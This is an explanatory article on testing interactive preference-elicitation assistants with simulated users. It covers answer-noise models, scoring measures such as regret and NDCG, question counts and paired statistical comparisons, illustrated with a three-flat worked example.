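# Simulated users in the evaluation of interactive decision-support systems

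## How an assistant is tested on simulated users

An interactive decision-support system helps a person choose among many options, such as flats, flights or cars. It asks questions, infers from the answers what the person values, and recommends an option. Researchers call this questioning "preference elicitation" and have long studied it in decision analysis, marketing and artificial intelligence.

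Such an assistant does its job well if it finds the option that suits the person best without asking too many questions. The questions are easy to count, but the recommendation is harder to judge because nobody has a record of which option suits a given person best, and often the person couldn't say either. Researchers therefore often begin with simulated users, programs that answer the assistant's questions in place of a person. The evaluator sets the simulated user's preferences in advance, hides them from the assistant, and checks whether the assistant's recommendation matches them. The result applies to real people only to the extent that the simulated preferences and answers resemble theirs.

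### The test loop

The evaluator starts with a table of options, each scored on a few criteria. Higher scores are always better, so a cheap flat scores high on price. *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) uses a table of 1,000 random options, chosen so that each would come first for some possible user. Options that could never come first would make the table longer without making the search harder.

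Next the evaluator draws a preference vector, which contains one weight for each criterion, with the weights summing to one. An option's utility for this user is the weighted sum of its scores. The distribution the vector is drawn from is called the prior, as is the distribution the assistant assumes before it asks any questions.

A common choice is a uniform prior, under which every possible vector is equally likely. Escamocher and colleagues point out that picking each weight at random between 0 and 1 and then rescaling the list does not give a uniform prior, because it produces too many users who care roughly equally about everything. In one of its tests, *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) instead used vectors learned from real film ratings, so that the simulated users at least had the spread of tastes found in an actual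 population.

The assistant, which has the table but not the vector, then starts asking questions. Typically it shows two options and asks which is better, and the simulated user computes both utilities and answers. The assistant revises its estimate of the weights and picks another question, until its stopping rule applies. The evaluator then compares the final recommendation with the option that the hidden vector ranks first. This process is repeated with a new vector each time, and the evaluator reports the average over a hundred or a thousand runs.

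### A worked example

For example, a simulated renter is looking at three flats and cares about price, commute and size. The evaluator has drawn the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so price counts for half.

| Flat | Price | Commute | Size | Utility for this renter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.51 |

B's utility, for example, is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.61. B is the right recommendation, but this renter loses only 0.02 of utility if the assistant recommends A instead, compared with 0.10 if it recommends C. This difference is a reason to score more than the number of right choices.

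If the assistant starts from a uniform prior, it expects each criterion to have a weight of one third on average, which gives B an expected score of 0.63, C 0.60 and A 0.50. It would correctly recommend B without learning anything about the renter, so a single run is very weak evidence of how well the assistant works. Across the uniform prior, B is the best flat for about 42% of users, C for about a third and A for about a quarter. An assistant that always recommended B without asking questions would therefore be right about 42% of the time on this table, and asking questions is only worthwhile if it raises that figure.

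The silent assistant fails for other users. For example, a renter with weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), who cares mostly about price, values A at 0.73 and B at only 0.55. A very simple questioning assistant succeeds by asking "A or B?", then asking the renter to choose between the winner and C, and recommending the flat chosen. These two questions find the best flat for every possible renter, as long as the answers are correct. With 1,000 options, the same method would take 999 questions, so a practical assistant has to use a few answers to narrow down the weights, and then use the weights to rule out options that it never shows.

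### How the simulated user answers

The simplest simulated user is deterministic, meaning it always gives the answer its preference vector implies. When asked "A or B?", the renter with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) says B every time, even if B scores only slightly higher than A.

People hesitate and slip, and a common way to imitate this is logistic answering. The chance that the user picks B over A then depends on the gap in utility u between them:

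P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (u(B) − u(A))))

For a choice between two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. The number s is the user's sensitivity. When s is 0, the user picks at random, and as s grows, the answers approach the deterministic ones. When s is 10, the renter picks B over A about 55% of the time, because the gap between them is 0.02. The gap between B and C is 0.10, so the renter picks B over C about 73% of the time.

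With this logistic renter, the knockout ends with B in only 40% of runs, with A in 31%, and with C, the worst of the three flats, in 29%. The renter's tastes have not changed. The knockout does badly because the assistant treats every answer as final.

An assistant that expects errors can treat an answer as evidence. In the Bayesian version, which Vendrov and colleagues use, the assistant multiplies the prior probability of each preference vector by the chance that a user with that vector would have given the answers so far. Suppose the renter has just picked B over A. A user with the true weights does this 55% of the time, and a user with the price-heavy weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) does it about 14% of the time. The answer multiplies the odds in favor of the true weights by roughly four. If the assistant had assumed that users never make errors, it would have permanently ruled out the price-heavy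 weights.

The effect of a given sensitivity depends on the scale of the utilities. Vendrov and colleagues use a temperature, which is one divided by the sensitivity. In a test on artificial data they set it to 0.1, which again gives a sensitivity of 10. But utilities in that test spread over many units, and a gap of one unit is enough to bring the chance of a wrong answer below one in 20,000. The same sensitivity that makes the renter waver makes these users answer almost perfectly, except when options are nearly tied. A reader can judge how noisy a simulated user is by how often it answers the assistant's questions wrongly.

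Escamocher and colleagues use a cruder model, in which the simulated user gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability, usually 10%, whatever the question. Such a renter picks B over A 90% of the time, and B over C just as often. Logistic users make most of their mistakes when the options are nearly equal and a mistake matters little, while fixed-error users are just as likely to go wrong on easy questions. Neither paper checks which pattern is closer to real people. The choice matters because an assistant tuned to handle one kind of error may cope badly with the other.

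Errors of either kind can affect which assistant looks good. Escamocher and colleagues found that when 10% of answers were wrong, a method that treats every answer as certain picked the right option in 60% of runs with three criteria and 28% with six. Their method, which keeps every preference vector that contradicts only a few answers, was right in at least 97% of runs, but it asked about twice as many questions (36 against 17 with six criteria).

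A test can also overstate an assistant's performance in a subtler way, by using simulated users that behave as the assistant assumes. In the experiments of Vendrov and colleagues, the simulated users compute utility as a weighted sum and answer by the logistic rule, and the assistant makes the same two assumptions when it interprets their answers. This is a matched model. A good result in a matched test shows that the method works if its assumptions are true, which is useful because some methods fail even then, but it is not evidence that the assumptions are true of real users.

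### Why evaluators use simulated users

The case for simulation was already familiar in market research by 2004, when Toubia, Hauser and Simester set it out in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*. A simulation shows whether a method runs. It lets researchers explore many controlled conditions, and others can repeat and extend the work. Most importantly, the evaluator controls the true weights, which nobody can observe in actual consumers.

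Researchers can set a simulated user's error rate exactly, which they cannot do with volunteers, and this control is easy to underrate. Escamocher and colleagues raised the error rate from zero to 25% in small steps. Their method's accuracy held at 100% up to an error rate of 15%, then fell to 94% and finally to 88%.

Simulation also makes comparisons between rival systems fairer. Toubia and colleagues tested every method of choosing questions on the same 1,000 simulated respondents, with the same true weights, so no method could score better because it had easier respondents. Exactly the same conditions are impossible with people, because a person who has used one assistant comes to the next with clearer ideas about what they want, and two separate groups always differ somewhat.

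Toubia and colleagues themselves call simulation experiments "but the first step in a stream of research", because researchers have to assume whatever they do not vary.

### Where the method comes from

The paper by Toubia and colleagues is about conjoint analysis, a set of market-research techniques in which respondents choose between product descriptions and the analyst works out how much each feature is worth to them. Earlier researchers mostly asked everyone the same questions or tailored them to the average respondent. Toubia and colleagues proposed adapting the questions to each individual. Their method keeps track of all the feature weights that fit a respondent's answers so far, then picks a question whose answer will rule out roughly half of them.

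When the simulated respondents had similar tastes and answered reliably, the adaptive questions recovered the weights with an error of 0.42, measured against the average size of a weight, compared with 0.69 for a standard fixed questionnaire. When the answers were erratic, the adaptive questions did worse, with an error of 1.03 compared with 0.96. Three years later, in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) described the earlier result as a mixed success. They traced the weakness to the method's deterministic treatment of answers, which lets one error carry over into later questions, and proposed a probabilistic treatment instead.

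The 2004 paper also included real people. A business school used the method to redesign its executive programmes, and 354 prospective students answered the questions. The school needed a single questionnaire, so the application could not compare the adaptive method with the alternatives, but it did provide an estimate of how reliably people answer. On the scale used in the simulations, where 0.5 represented erratic respondents and 3.0 reliable ones, the real respondents averaged 1.5. This is between the two settings, so it does not show which of the two simulation results applied to them.

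In artificial intelligence, a parallel line of work from the same decade based its questions on regret, the utility a user loses by taking the recommended option instead of the best one. A regret-based assistant keeps every utility function consistent with the user's answers and recommends the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. Early tests drew a random utility function for each run, and the simulated user answered every question accurately. Vendrov and colleagues used Bayesian methods that treat answers as evidence about which utility functions are probable, not as hard constraints. Their simulated users, which they call "true users", answer according to a logistic model.

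The method that works best can change with the population of simulated users. On artificial data, the best new method from Vendrov and colleagues cut regret from about 10 to 1 in five questions, while three older methods needed seven. On the film data, it needed six questions to remove about 90% of the initial regret, while a simple older heuristic needed five. Vendrov and colleagues leave studies with people to future work.

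Viappiani, Faltings and Pu had taken that further step much earlier, in 2006. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* studied an assistant that shows examples and lets the user criticise them. A student looking for a room may first mention only the rent, and think of the distance to the university when a closer flat appears on the screen. The assistant therefore adds a few suggestions to its best matches, chosen to draw out preferences the user has not yet stated.

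To pick a strategy for choosing suggestions, the researchers simulated 100 users with random hidden preferences. A simulated user stated a hidden preference whenever a suggestion would become the best option once that preference was taken into account. In catalogues of 200 options, random suggestions uncovered 5% of the hidden preferences, a deliberately varied selection 54%, and the researchers' own probabilistic strategy more than 90%. The size of this lead is partly due to the set-up, because the probabilistic strategy selects options that are likely to become best once the user adds a preference, and the simulated user states a preference precisely when shown such an option.

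Viappiani and colleagues wrote that their strategies rested on many assumptions about how users behave, and that only real users could truly test them. So they recruited 40 people, mostly students, to search for housing both with and without suggestions. Since there was no hidden vector to supply the right answer, each participant afterwards went through all 100 listings and named the one he or she liked best.

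Among those who began without suggestions, 45% found their best flat at the first attempt, and 80% had found it after a second search with suggestions. Practice could explain part of that gain, but it is a poor explanation for all of it, because accuracy in the group that had suggestions first fell from 72% to 67% when they were removed. The study supports the central assumption that a well-chosen example prompts people to say more about what they want. However, it tested only the winning strategy against having no suggestions, so the ranking of the strategies still depends on results from simulated users.

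## The scores: right choices, ranking quality and number of questions

Viappiani and colleagues counted a housing search as a success only if it ended at the participant's favourite flat, so a flat that was almost as good counted as a failure. Other researchers give partial credit, and the way they give it can change which of two assistants scores higher. For example, the renter described earlier gets a utility of 0.61 from flat B, 0.59 from flat A and 0.51 from flat C.

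Suppose an assistant has asked this renter a few questions and estimates the weights as (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) instead of the true (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). It gives price slightly too much weight and ranks the flats A, B, C instead of the correct B, A, C.

### Scoring the recommendation

The simplest score is top-k accuracy:

top-k accuracy = runs in which the truly best option is among the k ranked highest / all runs

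In this run, top-1 accuracy is 0 and top-2 accuracy is 1, because B is ranked second. The top-2 score is weak evidence of a good ranking, since a random order of three flats would put the best one in the top two in two runs out of three on average.

Regret measures how much the renter loses by following the advice:

regret = utility of the best option − utility of the recommended option

Here the regret is 0.61 − 0.59 = 0.02. Regret depends on the scale of the utilities, so an evaluator can compare regrets from two studies only after dividing each by the difference in utility between the best and worst options.

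### Scoring the whole ranking

An evaluator can also go through every pair of options and check whether the assistant put the better one first. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order. The assistant has A and B the wrong way round but places both correctly above C, so it gets two pairs out of three, or 0.67. Kendall's tau uses the same counts:

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs = (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33

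Without ties, tau is simply twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. Guessing gives 0.5 on one scale and 0 on the other.

Both scores treat a mistake at the bottom of the list like a mistake at the top. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) gives the top more weight. Each option contributes a gain, here its utility, divided by a discount that grows with its position i:

DCG = sum over positions of gain(i) / log2(i + 1)

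The discounts for the first three positions are 1, 1.58 and 2. The evaluator then divides by the DCG of the perfect order:

NDCG = (0.59/1 + 0.61/1.58 + 0.51/2) / (0.61/1 + 0.59/1.58 + 0.51/2) = 0.994

The worst possible order of these flats, C, A, B, still scores 0.960, and a random order averages 0.982, so a score near 1 can mean a poor ranking. Even on a list of 1,000 options whose utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a random order scores about 0.90. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) proves that with this discount NDCG approaches 1 for any ranking method as the list grows, although it still consistently distinguishes substantially different methods. A difference in NDCG between two assistants can therefore be informative even when their individual scores are not.

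The score also depends on what counts as a gain. *Entropy Guided Diversification and Preference Elicitation in Agentic Recommendation Systems* (Tran, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a car-shopping assistant on 150 simulated shoppers and used a language model to mark each recommended car as satisfactory or not, which makes every gain 1 or 0. If such a judge accepted only flat B, the ranking A, B, C would score 0.63 instead of 0.994.

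The scores can disagree about which assistant is better. An assistant that asks nothing and assumes equal weights ranks the flats B, C, A.

| Score | After questions: A, B, C | No questions: B, C, A |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 0 | 1 |
| Top-2 accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Regret | 0.02 | 0 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| NDCG (utilities as gains) | 0.994 | 0.992 |

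The silent assistant recommends the right flat. The questioning assistant recommends the wrong one but has the higher NDCG, because it swaps two nearly equal flats, while the silent assistant puts C above the much better A. The questioning assistant's estimate of the weights is also closer to the truth. Kendall's tau is the same for both, since each ranks one pair in the wrong order.

The questioning assistant's error counts as a complete failure on top-1 accuracy because that score doesn't depend on how close the two flats are. The error has little effect on regret and NDCG because both weight it by the 0.02 difference in utility between the flats. Kendall's tau falls in between only because the list is so short. If an assistant swapped the top two of 1,000 options and ranked the rest correctly, its tau would be 0.999996.

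Top-1 accuracy suits a search for a specific item, such as a product the person already has in mind. Top-k accuracy suits a shortlist that the person will read, with k set to the length of the list. Regret is a better score when the assistant chooses for the person and a nearly equal option would do. NDCG suits a long list that people read from the top and may stop reading partway. Kendall's tau suits the rarer case where the whole order matters, as when a committee ranks applications before it knows how many it can fund.

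### Counting questions

The simplest way to account for the number of questions is to have every assistant ask the same number, say ten, and compare their recommendations. But many assistants have their own rules for when to stop. The one that Tran and colleagues built stops when it reaches a set maximum, when the user seems impatient, or when the remaining cars no longer differ much on anything it could still ask about.

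With a stopping rule, methods can differ in both accuracy and the number of questions they ask. The error-tolerant method of Escamocher and colleagues was right far more often than its rival, but with six criteria it asked an average of 36 questions, compared with 17 for the rival. Those averages don't show which method would have been ahead after 17 questions, so that comparison needs a curve of accuracy after each question.

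Zou, Chen and Kanoulas (2020), in *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems*, reported results of this kind for online shopping. Their simulated users knew the product they wanted and answered every question about it correctly. For pet supplies, the scores for finding the product among the top five were:

| Questions asked | Zou, Chen and Kanoulas's method | Older Bayesian search | Questions about product features | Random questions | No questions, past ratings only |
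|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The assistant that asks nothing and relies on past ratings scores higher than the others do after two questions. After five questions, the feature-based assistant is well ahead of the older Bayesian search, but after ten it is far behind because it has run out of questions. Reporting the scores for only one number of questions could therefore make either of these two look better.

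A cap on the number of questions distorts the average. Suppose three users would need 4, 6 and 50 questions, an average of 20. With a cap of 20 questions, the average falls to 10, and if the evaluator leaves out the run that failed, it falls to 5. An assistant that often fails can look quick. The median is 6 with or without the cap, provided the failed run is included. The share of runs that hit the cap is also worth reporting.

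Counting questions also ignores differences in how much effort they take. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with paralysis how an assistive robot should behave. In 30 minutes they completed about 41 of 153 pairwise comparisons, or one every 44 seconds. A questionnaire on the same preferences took them about four minutes, and describing their preferences freely took about six.

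Some questions are also more tiring than others. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gives each question a penalty of one point, plus up to one point if it is hard to read and up to one more if it was not worth asking, for instance because the user had already given the answer. A language model rates readability and whether the question was worth asking. Two human annotators then compared pairs of conversations. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators found the one with the higher total penalty more tiring in 75% of the cases where they had a preference. When the numbers differed, they found the conversation with more questions more tiring in only 62.5%. Most of the penalty's advantage at equal counts came from the rating of whether a question was worth asking. The annotators read simulated conversations and took no part in them,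 so their judgements are only a rough guide to what a user would feel.

Answering questions can also change what people do with the recommendation. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an assistant that asked either two clarifying questions or none. Each participant received one sound recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement. People who had answered questions were more satisfied, spent less time checking, and more often accepted the recommendation unchanged, even when it was faulty. The assistant also tailored its recommendations to their answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of tailoring. Either way, a test whose simulated users only answer questions will miss this loss of scrutiny, because those users never check a recommendation.

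### Scoring gains against time

An evaluation can compare quick and slow questions by measuring the time users spend on them. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) scored assistants this way with 388 human participants. It tested GATE (generative active task elicitation), in which a language model writes its own questions. Each participant spent up to five minutes answering such questions, labelling examples, or writing a description of what they wanted. The participant then judged test cases, such as whether they would read each of 16 articles, and the language model GPT-4 predicted those judgements from the transcript.

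The score starts from p(correct), the probability that GPT-4 gave to the participant's actual answer. If it put the chance of a "yes" at 0.8, p(correct) is 0.8 when the participant said yes and 0.2 when the participant said no. The researchers calculated the average gain in p(correct) after each minute of the conversation, and took the area under the resulting curve:

score = area, from 0 to 5 minutes, under [p(correct) after t minutes − p(correct) before any interaction]

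Scoring by the area under the curve rewards early gains. Suppose one method gains 0.10 in the first minute and nothing afterwards, while another gains 0.02 every minute. Both reach 0.10 after five minutes, but the areas are 0.45 and 0.25. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) explain in the preprint of the same title that they extended the last value to the five-minute mark and subtracted the time the language model took to respond, so the clock measures only the person's time. Slow responses therefore don't lower the score, though a real user would have to wait for them.

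On this score, the model's open-ended questions beat the older methods for choosing articles and judging which email addresses are valid, and matched them for moral judgements. The participants also rated mental demand from 1 to 7, and generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description.

The preprint also includes a test with simulated users, whom GPT-4 played from short descriptions. These personas have no human answering time, so Li and colleagues counted turns instead and rescored the human conversations the same way. Methods that did well with the personas generally did well with people on articles and email addresses, but not on moral judgements.

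### How many questions people answer

An accuracy curve that runs to 20 questions is useful only if people will answer that many. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, gave online workers a product to find and let them stop whenever they liked. In one condition the system replaced every wrong answer with the right one, much like a test with deterministic simulated users, and in the other it used the workers' own answers.

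| | Corrected answers | Actual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53 | 48 |
| Questions answered per product, mean | 11.4 | 21 |
| Questions answered per product, median | 7 | 14 |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |

The workers were wrong about 17% of the time in the first condition and 12% in the second. When the system had to use the wrong answers, people answered about twice as many questions and were much less likely to stop because they had succeeded. A test with perfect answers would have considerably underestimated the effort.

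Many people stopped because they were finished, so the averages don't show the most questions people would tolerate. In the exit questionnaire of the first condition, about half said they would answer six to ten questions. In the smaller human study by Zou, Chen and Kanoulas, 21 workers answered an average of 15 questions per product, and 71% said they were willing to answer between 10 and 20. Those workers gave wrong answers only 1.5% of the time, perhaps because they had already seen the terms the questions would ask about.

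More recent evidence points to similar numbers. In *RecQuest* (2025), paid participants looking for a bicycle, camera, laptop or pair of running shoes averaged about ten turns. They found the target in 68% of the bicycle conversations but only 29% of the camera ones. At the low end, Tran and colleagues showed 12 people the results of asking no questions, one or two. Nine ranked the results after two questions best, and nobody gave the top rank to the results without questions.

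Most of this evidence comes from paid workers looking for an assigned product. Someone choosing a flat has more reason to be patient than these workers, and someone buying a phone cable has less. Results at around ten questions are reasonably safe to apply to people, but results for an assistant that needs 36 would require evidence that people stay that long.

### Making a comparison fair

Two assistants should face the same simulated users. The evaluator can then subtract one score from the other for each user, which removes the differences between easy and hard users. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for language models that answer the same test questions, and simulated users can take the place of those questions. If d is the difference for one user and n the number of users, then

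standard error = √(variance of d / n)

Suppose two assistants are tested on the same 100 users, and the first finds the best option for 70 of them and the second for 60. If the evaluator treats the results as coming from two unrelated groups, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −3 to 23 percentage points, which is inconclusive. If only the first assistant succeeded for 12 users, only the second for 2, and both had the same outcome for the other 86, the paired interval runs from 3 to 17 points, which excludes zero.

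These intervals rely on an approximation that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. An exact test shows that a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3% of the time if the assistants were equally good.

With more systems and more scores, some differences will look significant by chance. *SimInter* (2026), which compares ways of building simulated users, tests each method on the same 100 users, averages four conversations per user, and runs paired tests on those averages. It then corrects for having run 24 tests, since about one would otherwise come out significant even if the methods did not differ. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired approach to more than two systems. *evalci* (2026), a software library, corrects across every pair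 of systems, including pairs a researcher might prefer not to report.

A score also needs lower and upper reference points. Comparing an assistant with one that asks random questions shows whether its choice of questions helps, and comparing it with one that asks nothing shows whether asking helps at all. In the customer-service tests of Zhang and colleagues, agents limited to one, two or three questions kept 86% to 94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. But agents that asked nothing already earned much of that reward. Agents limited to one, two and three questions kept 49%, 71% and 80%, respectively, of the gain from unlimited questions.

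For the ceiling, an assistant that knows the true preference vector always picks the best option. When users make errors, a lower but more informative ceiling is the score of the same assistant with the errors corrected, as in the first condition of Zou, Kanoulas and Liu. The evaluator can then report how much of the distance an assistant has covered:

share of possible gain = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

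On the three-flat table, the silent assistant is right for about 42% of users. An assistant that is right for 71% is halfway between that score and 100%.

Finally, the interval should reflect how many different users the evaluator drew. Suppose 50 simulated users each go through 20 runs, and the answers contain random errors. That makes 1,000 runs but still only 50 sets of preferences. Miller splits the uncertainty into two parts, which for n users and K runs per user gives

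variance of the average = (variance between users + variance within a user / K) / n

Suppose an assistant is tested in 1,000 runs, 20 with each of 50 simulated users, and is right half the time, with a variance of 0.09 between users and 0.16 within a user. Treating the runs as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, but the correct figure is 4.4 points. More runs with the same 50 users could not reduce it below 4.2, whereas one run with each of 1,000 different users would reduce it to 1.6. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. One remedy, which *evalci* offers, is to resample whole groups of related runs when calculating the confidence interval.

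Published error bars often show only how much scores vary between repeated runs. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), which tests how well language models act as described people, reran two models three times on the same personas and found that pass rates differed by one to two points on average. A new set of personas could change the result by more. Tran and colleagues likewise report the spread over three runs, not over their 150 shoppers. They also created several shoppers from a single car review by rewriting it for different car models, so the number of independent users may be well below 150.

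## Decisive: finding a hidden preference vector with trade-off questions

So far the assistant has started with a finished table of option scores, but a person choosing a flat or a car usually starts with listings and reviews. *Decisive* (Jain, Mulay and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that extracts the table from documents, scoring each option on each criterion. It then learns a user's preference vector from pairwise trade-off questions, such as whether the user prefers a cheaper flat or one with a better commute.

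Decisive uses Bayesian inference to update its estimate of the preference vector, and picks the questions that should be most informative about the final decision. Jain and colleagues compared it with general-purpose language models and existing decision-making frameworks, and report that it improved decision accuracy by up to 20% over strong baselines. Since 20% is the largest gain, the typical gain was smaller. The figure also combines the effects of reading the documents, interpreting the answers and choosing the questions.

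Simulated users are most useful for studying the choice of questions. If they always answer truthfully, choosing a question becomes a problem in geometry.

### How each answer narrows the search

The renter's three weights sum to one, so every possible preference vector is a point in a triangle. The corners stand for renters who care only about price, only about commute or only about size. The question "B or C?" divides the triangle along a straight line where the two flats have equal utility. B's lead over C is 0.2 × price weight + 0.2 × commute weight − 0.3 × size weight, which is positive whenever the size weight is below 0.4. If the renter says B and never makes errors, the assistant can discard every vector with a size weight above 0.4, which removes 36% of the triangle. With more criteria, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional shape, but each answer still rules out every vector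 on one side of a flat boundary.

Suppose the renter also prefers B to A. The assistant can now stop asking questions, because B is the best flat under every remaining vector. The price weight could still be anything from 0 to 0.6, but narrowing that range would not change the recommendation.

This is why it matters that Decisive looks for information about the decision. Information is measurable in bits, where one bit is what a yes/no answer provides when both answers are equally likely. With a uniform prior, the three possible questions about the flats compare as follows:

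| Question | Answers across all renters | Bits about the weights | Bits about which flat is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| B or C? | 64% B, 36% C | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| A or C? | 33% A, 67% C | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| A or B? | 27% A, 73% B | 0.84 | 0.73 |

"A or C?" divides the renters more evenly than "A or B?", so the assistant learns more about the weights from asking it. But two thirds of renters answer C, and among them B and C are equally likely to be the best flat. "A or B?" is therefore more useful for choosing a flat.

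Other assistants choose questions with different goals. *GUIDE* (2026) extends a method that chooses questions to learn about the preferences themselves. Vendrov and colleagues use the expected value of information, the average amount by which hearing the answer raises the utility of the recommended option. On this measure, "B or C?" and "A or B?" score about 0.036 each, and "A or C?" scores 0.032. Unlike a count of bits, this measure assigns little value to settling which of two nearly equal flats is better.

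### The smallest possible number of questions

However well an assistant chooses its questions, there is a limit to how few it can ask. A series of k yes/no answers can distinguish at most 2^k cases. If p(i) is the probability that option i is the best one, an assistant that always finds the best option needs on average at least

H = sum over options of p(i) × log2(1/p(i))

questions. This is the entropy of the winning option, in bits. With eight equally likely winners it is 3. For the three flats it is 1.55, so the knockout described earlier, which always takes two questions, is close to the limit. With 1,000 equally likely winners the limit is about 10 questions, compared with 999 for the knockout.

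An assistant that accepts some mistakes can stop sooner, but the number of answers it gets still limits its accuracy. Two yes/no answers can lead to only four different recommendations, so if eight options are equally likely to be the best, the assistant can be right at most half the time.

*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) includes a puzzle that shows how close to this limit an assistant can get. The assistant has to identify hidden logic circuits by asking for one output at a time, and every answer is correct. The three versions of the puzzle have 252, 3,924 and 2,886 possible solutions, or 8.0, 11.9 and 11.5 bits. An assistant that always asked the most informative question settled on the right solution after an average of 9.2, 12.3 and 11.3 questions. The last average is slightly below 11.5 because a leading guess can be right before the answers have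 ruled out every alternative. An assistant that asked random questions needed between 16 and 18, close to the puzzle's maximum of 18.

### Two tests with truthful users

Li, Chang and Garcia also ran a film-recommendation test much like the example with the flats. Each simulated user has eight hidden weights, each equally likely to be 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9. The assistant asks ten questions, each about a pair of films chosen from 20 that the user has seen, and then recommends one of 40 unseen films. The user picks the film with the higher utility, or reports no preference if the two tie exactly. There are 1,000 users, 50 for each of 20 film tables.

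| Choice of questions | Estimate of the weights | Best film found | Average rank of the recommended film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Approximate | 37% | 4.5 |
| Most informative | Approximate | 41% | 3.8 |
| Predicted answer closest to even odds | Approximate | 43% | 3.4 |
| Most informative | Near-exact | 56% | 2.4 |

A random recommendation would be the best film about once in 40 runs, so all four assistants learned a lot from their questions. With the same approximate method of estimating the weights, an assistant that asked informative questions found the best film only 4 percentage points more often than one that asked random questions. A more exact estimate added 15 points. On 3,600 other simulated users, the two gains were 5 and 11 points. Some of the larger gain probably came from better questions, because the assistant uses its estimate of the weights to choose them. Even so,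 how the assistant interpreted the answers mattered at least as much as its rule for choosing questions.

The result also shows that performance can fall far short of the entropy bound. The best assistant missed the top film in 44% of runs, even though identifying one of forty possible winners takes at most 5.3 bits and ten questions should be enough for that. The assistant could ask only about films the user had seen. Those questions divide the weight space along boundaries that rarely coincide with the boundaries between regions where different unseen films are best.

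*Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests an assistant called Pep, which tailors written answers to the user instead of recommending an option. Each problem has 20 to 30 possible criteria, such as how formal the answer should be, and a typical user cares about two to four of them. A language model plays the user and is instructed to answer briefly from a fixed list of preferences and to volunteer nothing.

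Pep scored between 77 and 87 after five questions, depending on the subject, on a scale where a generic answer scores 0 and an answer based on the user's full list of preferences scores 100. Answers written for the average user, without any questions, already scored between 72 and 82. Pep's questions and inferences therefore closed only 16% to 29% of the gap between those scores and 100. Most of the score came from knowledge of the population, which was drawn from the same benchmark as the simulated users. When Bose and colleagues replaced Pep's adaptive questions with random ones, six random questions did about as well as five adaptive ones.

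### What one wrong answer does

Cutting away part of the weight space is safe only if the answer is right. Suppose an assistant discards every vector that contradicts any answer, and each of eight answers is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The true vector survives with probability

0.9^8 = 0.43

In the other 57% of runs, the assistant has permanently ruled out the true preference vector, and asking more questions only creates more chances for error.

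The assistant may still recommend the right option in some of those runs, because the vectors that make an option best can lie on both sides of a wrong cut. The true vector would remain a candidate after 17 questions in about 17% of runs. In Escamocher and colleagues' six-criteria test, the error-blind method asked 17 questions on average and found the right option more often than that, but still in only 28% of runs.

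Chen and Wong (2024), in *Robust Best Point Selection under Unreliable User Feedback*, found the same weakness in a much larger search. On a table of a million options with four criteria, methods that ignore user errors found the best option less than 70% of the time. Chen and Wong's error-tolerant methods found it nearly 100% of the time in most experiments.

An assistant can also make mistakes when every answer it receives is correct. Li, Chang and Garcia trained a language model to imitate a Bayesian assistant in a word-guessing game. In about 2% of games, the model wrongly crossed the secret word off its list of candidates. It then repeated a single guess until its 40 attempts ran out.

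Repeating questions reduces errors when a user makes random slips. If the assistant asks each of the eight questions three times and takes the majority answer, the error rate per question falls from 10% to 2.8%, and the true vector survives in 80% of runs. This requires 24 questions instead of eight. With a deterministic simulated user, repeating a question provides no new information because the answer is always the same.

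Repeating a question doesn't help if the user makes the same mistake every time. Chen and Wong give the example of a buyer who consistently prefers a car reduced from $10,000 to $5,000 over a slightly better car that always cost $5,000. They call this a persistent error, and in their experiments the accuracy of majority-vote methods fell by more than 10% when errors were persistent instead of random. Their model assumes that errors on different pairs are independent, but a buyer who is drawn to discounts would probably misjudge every pair that includes a discounted car.

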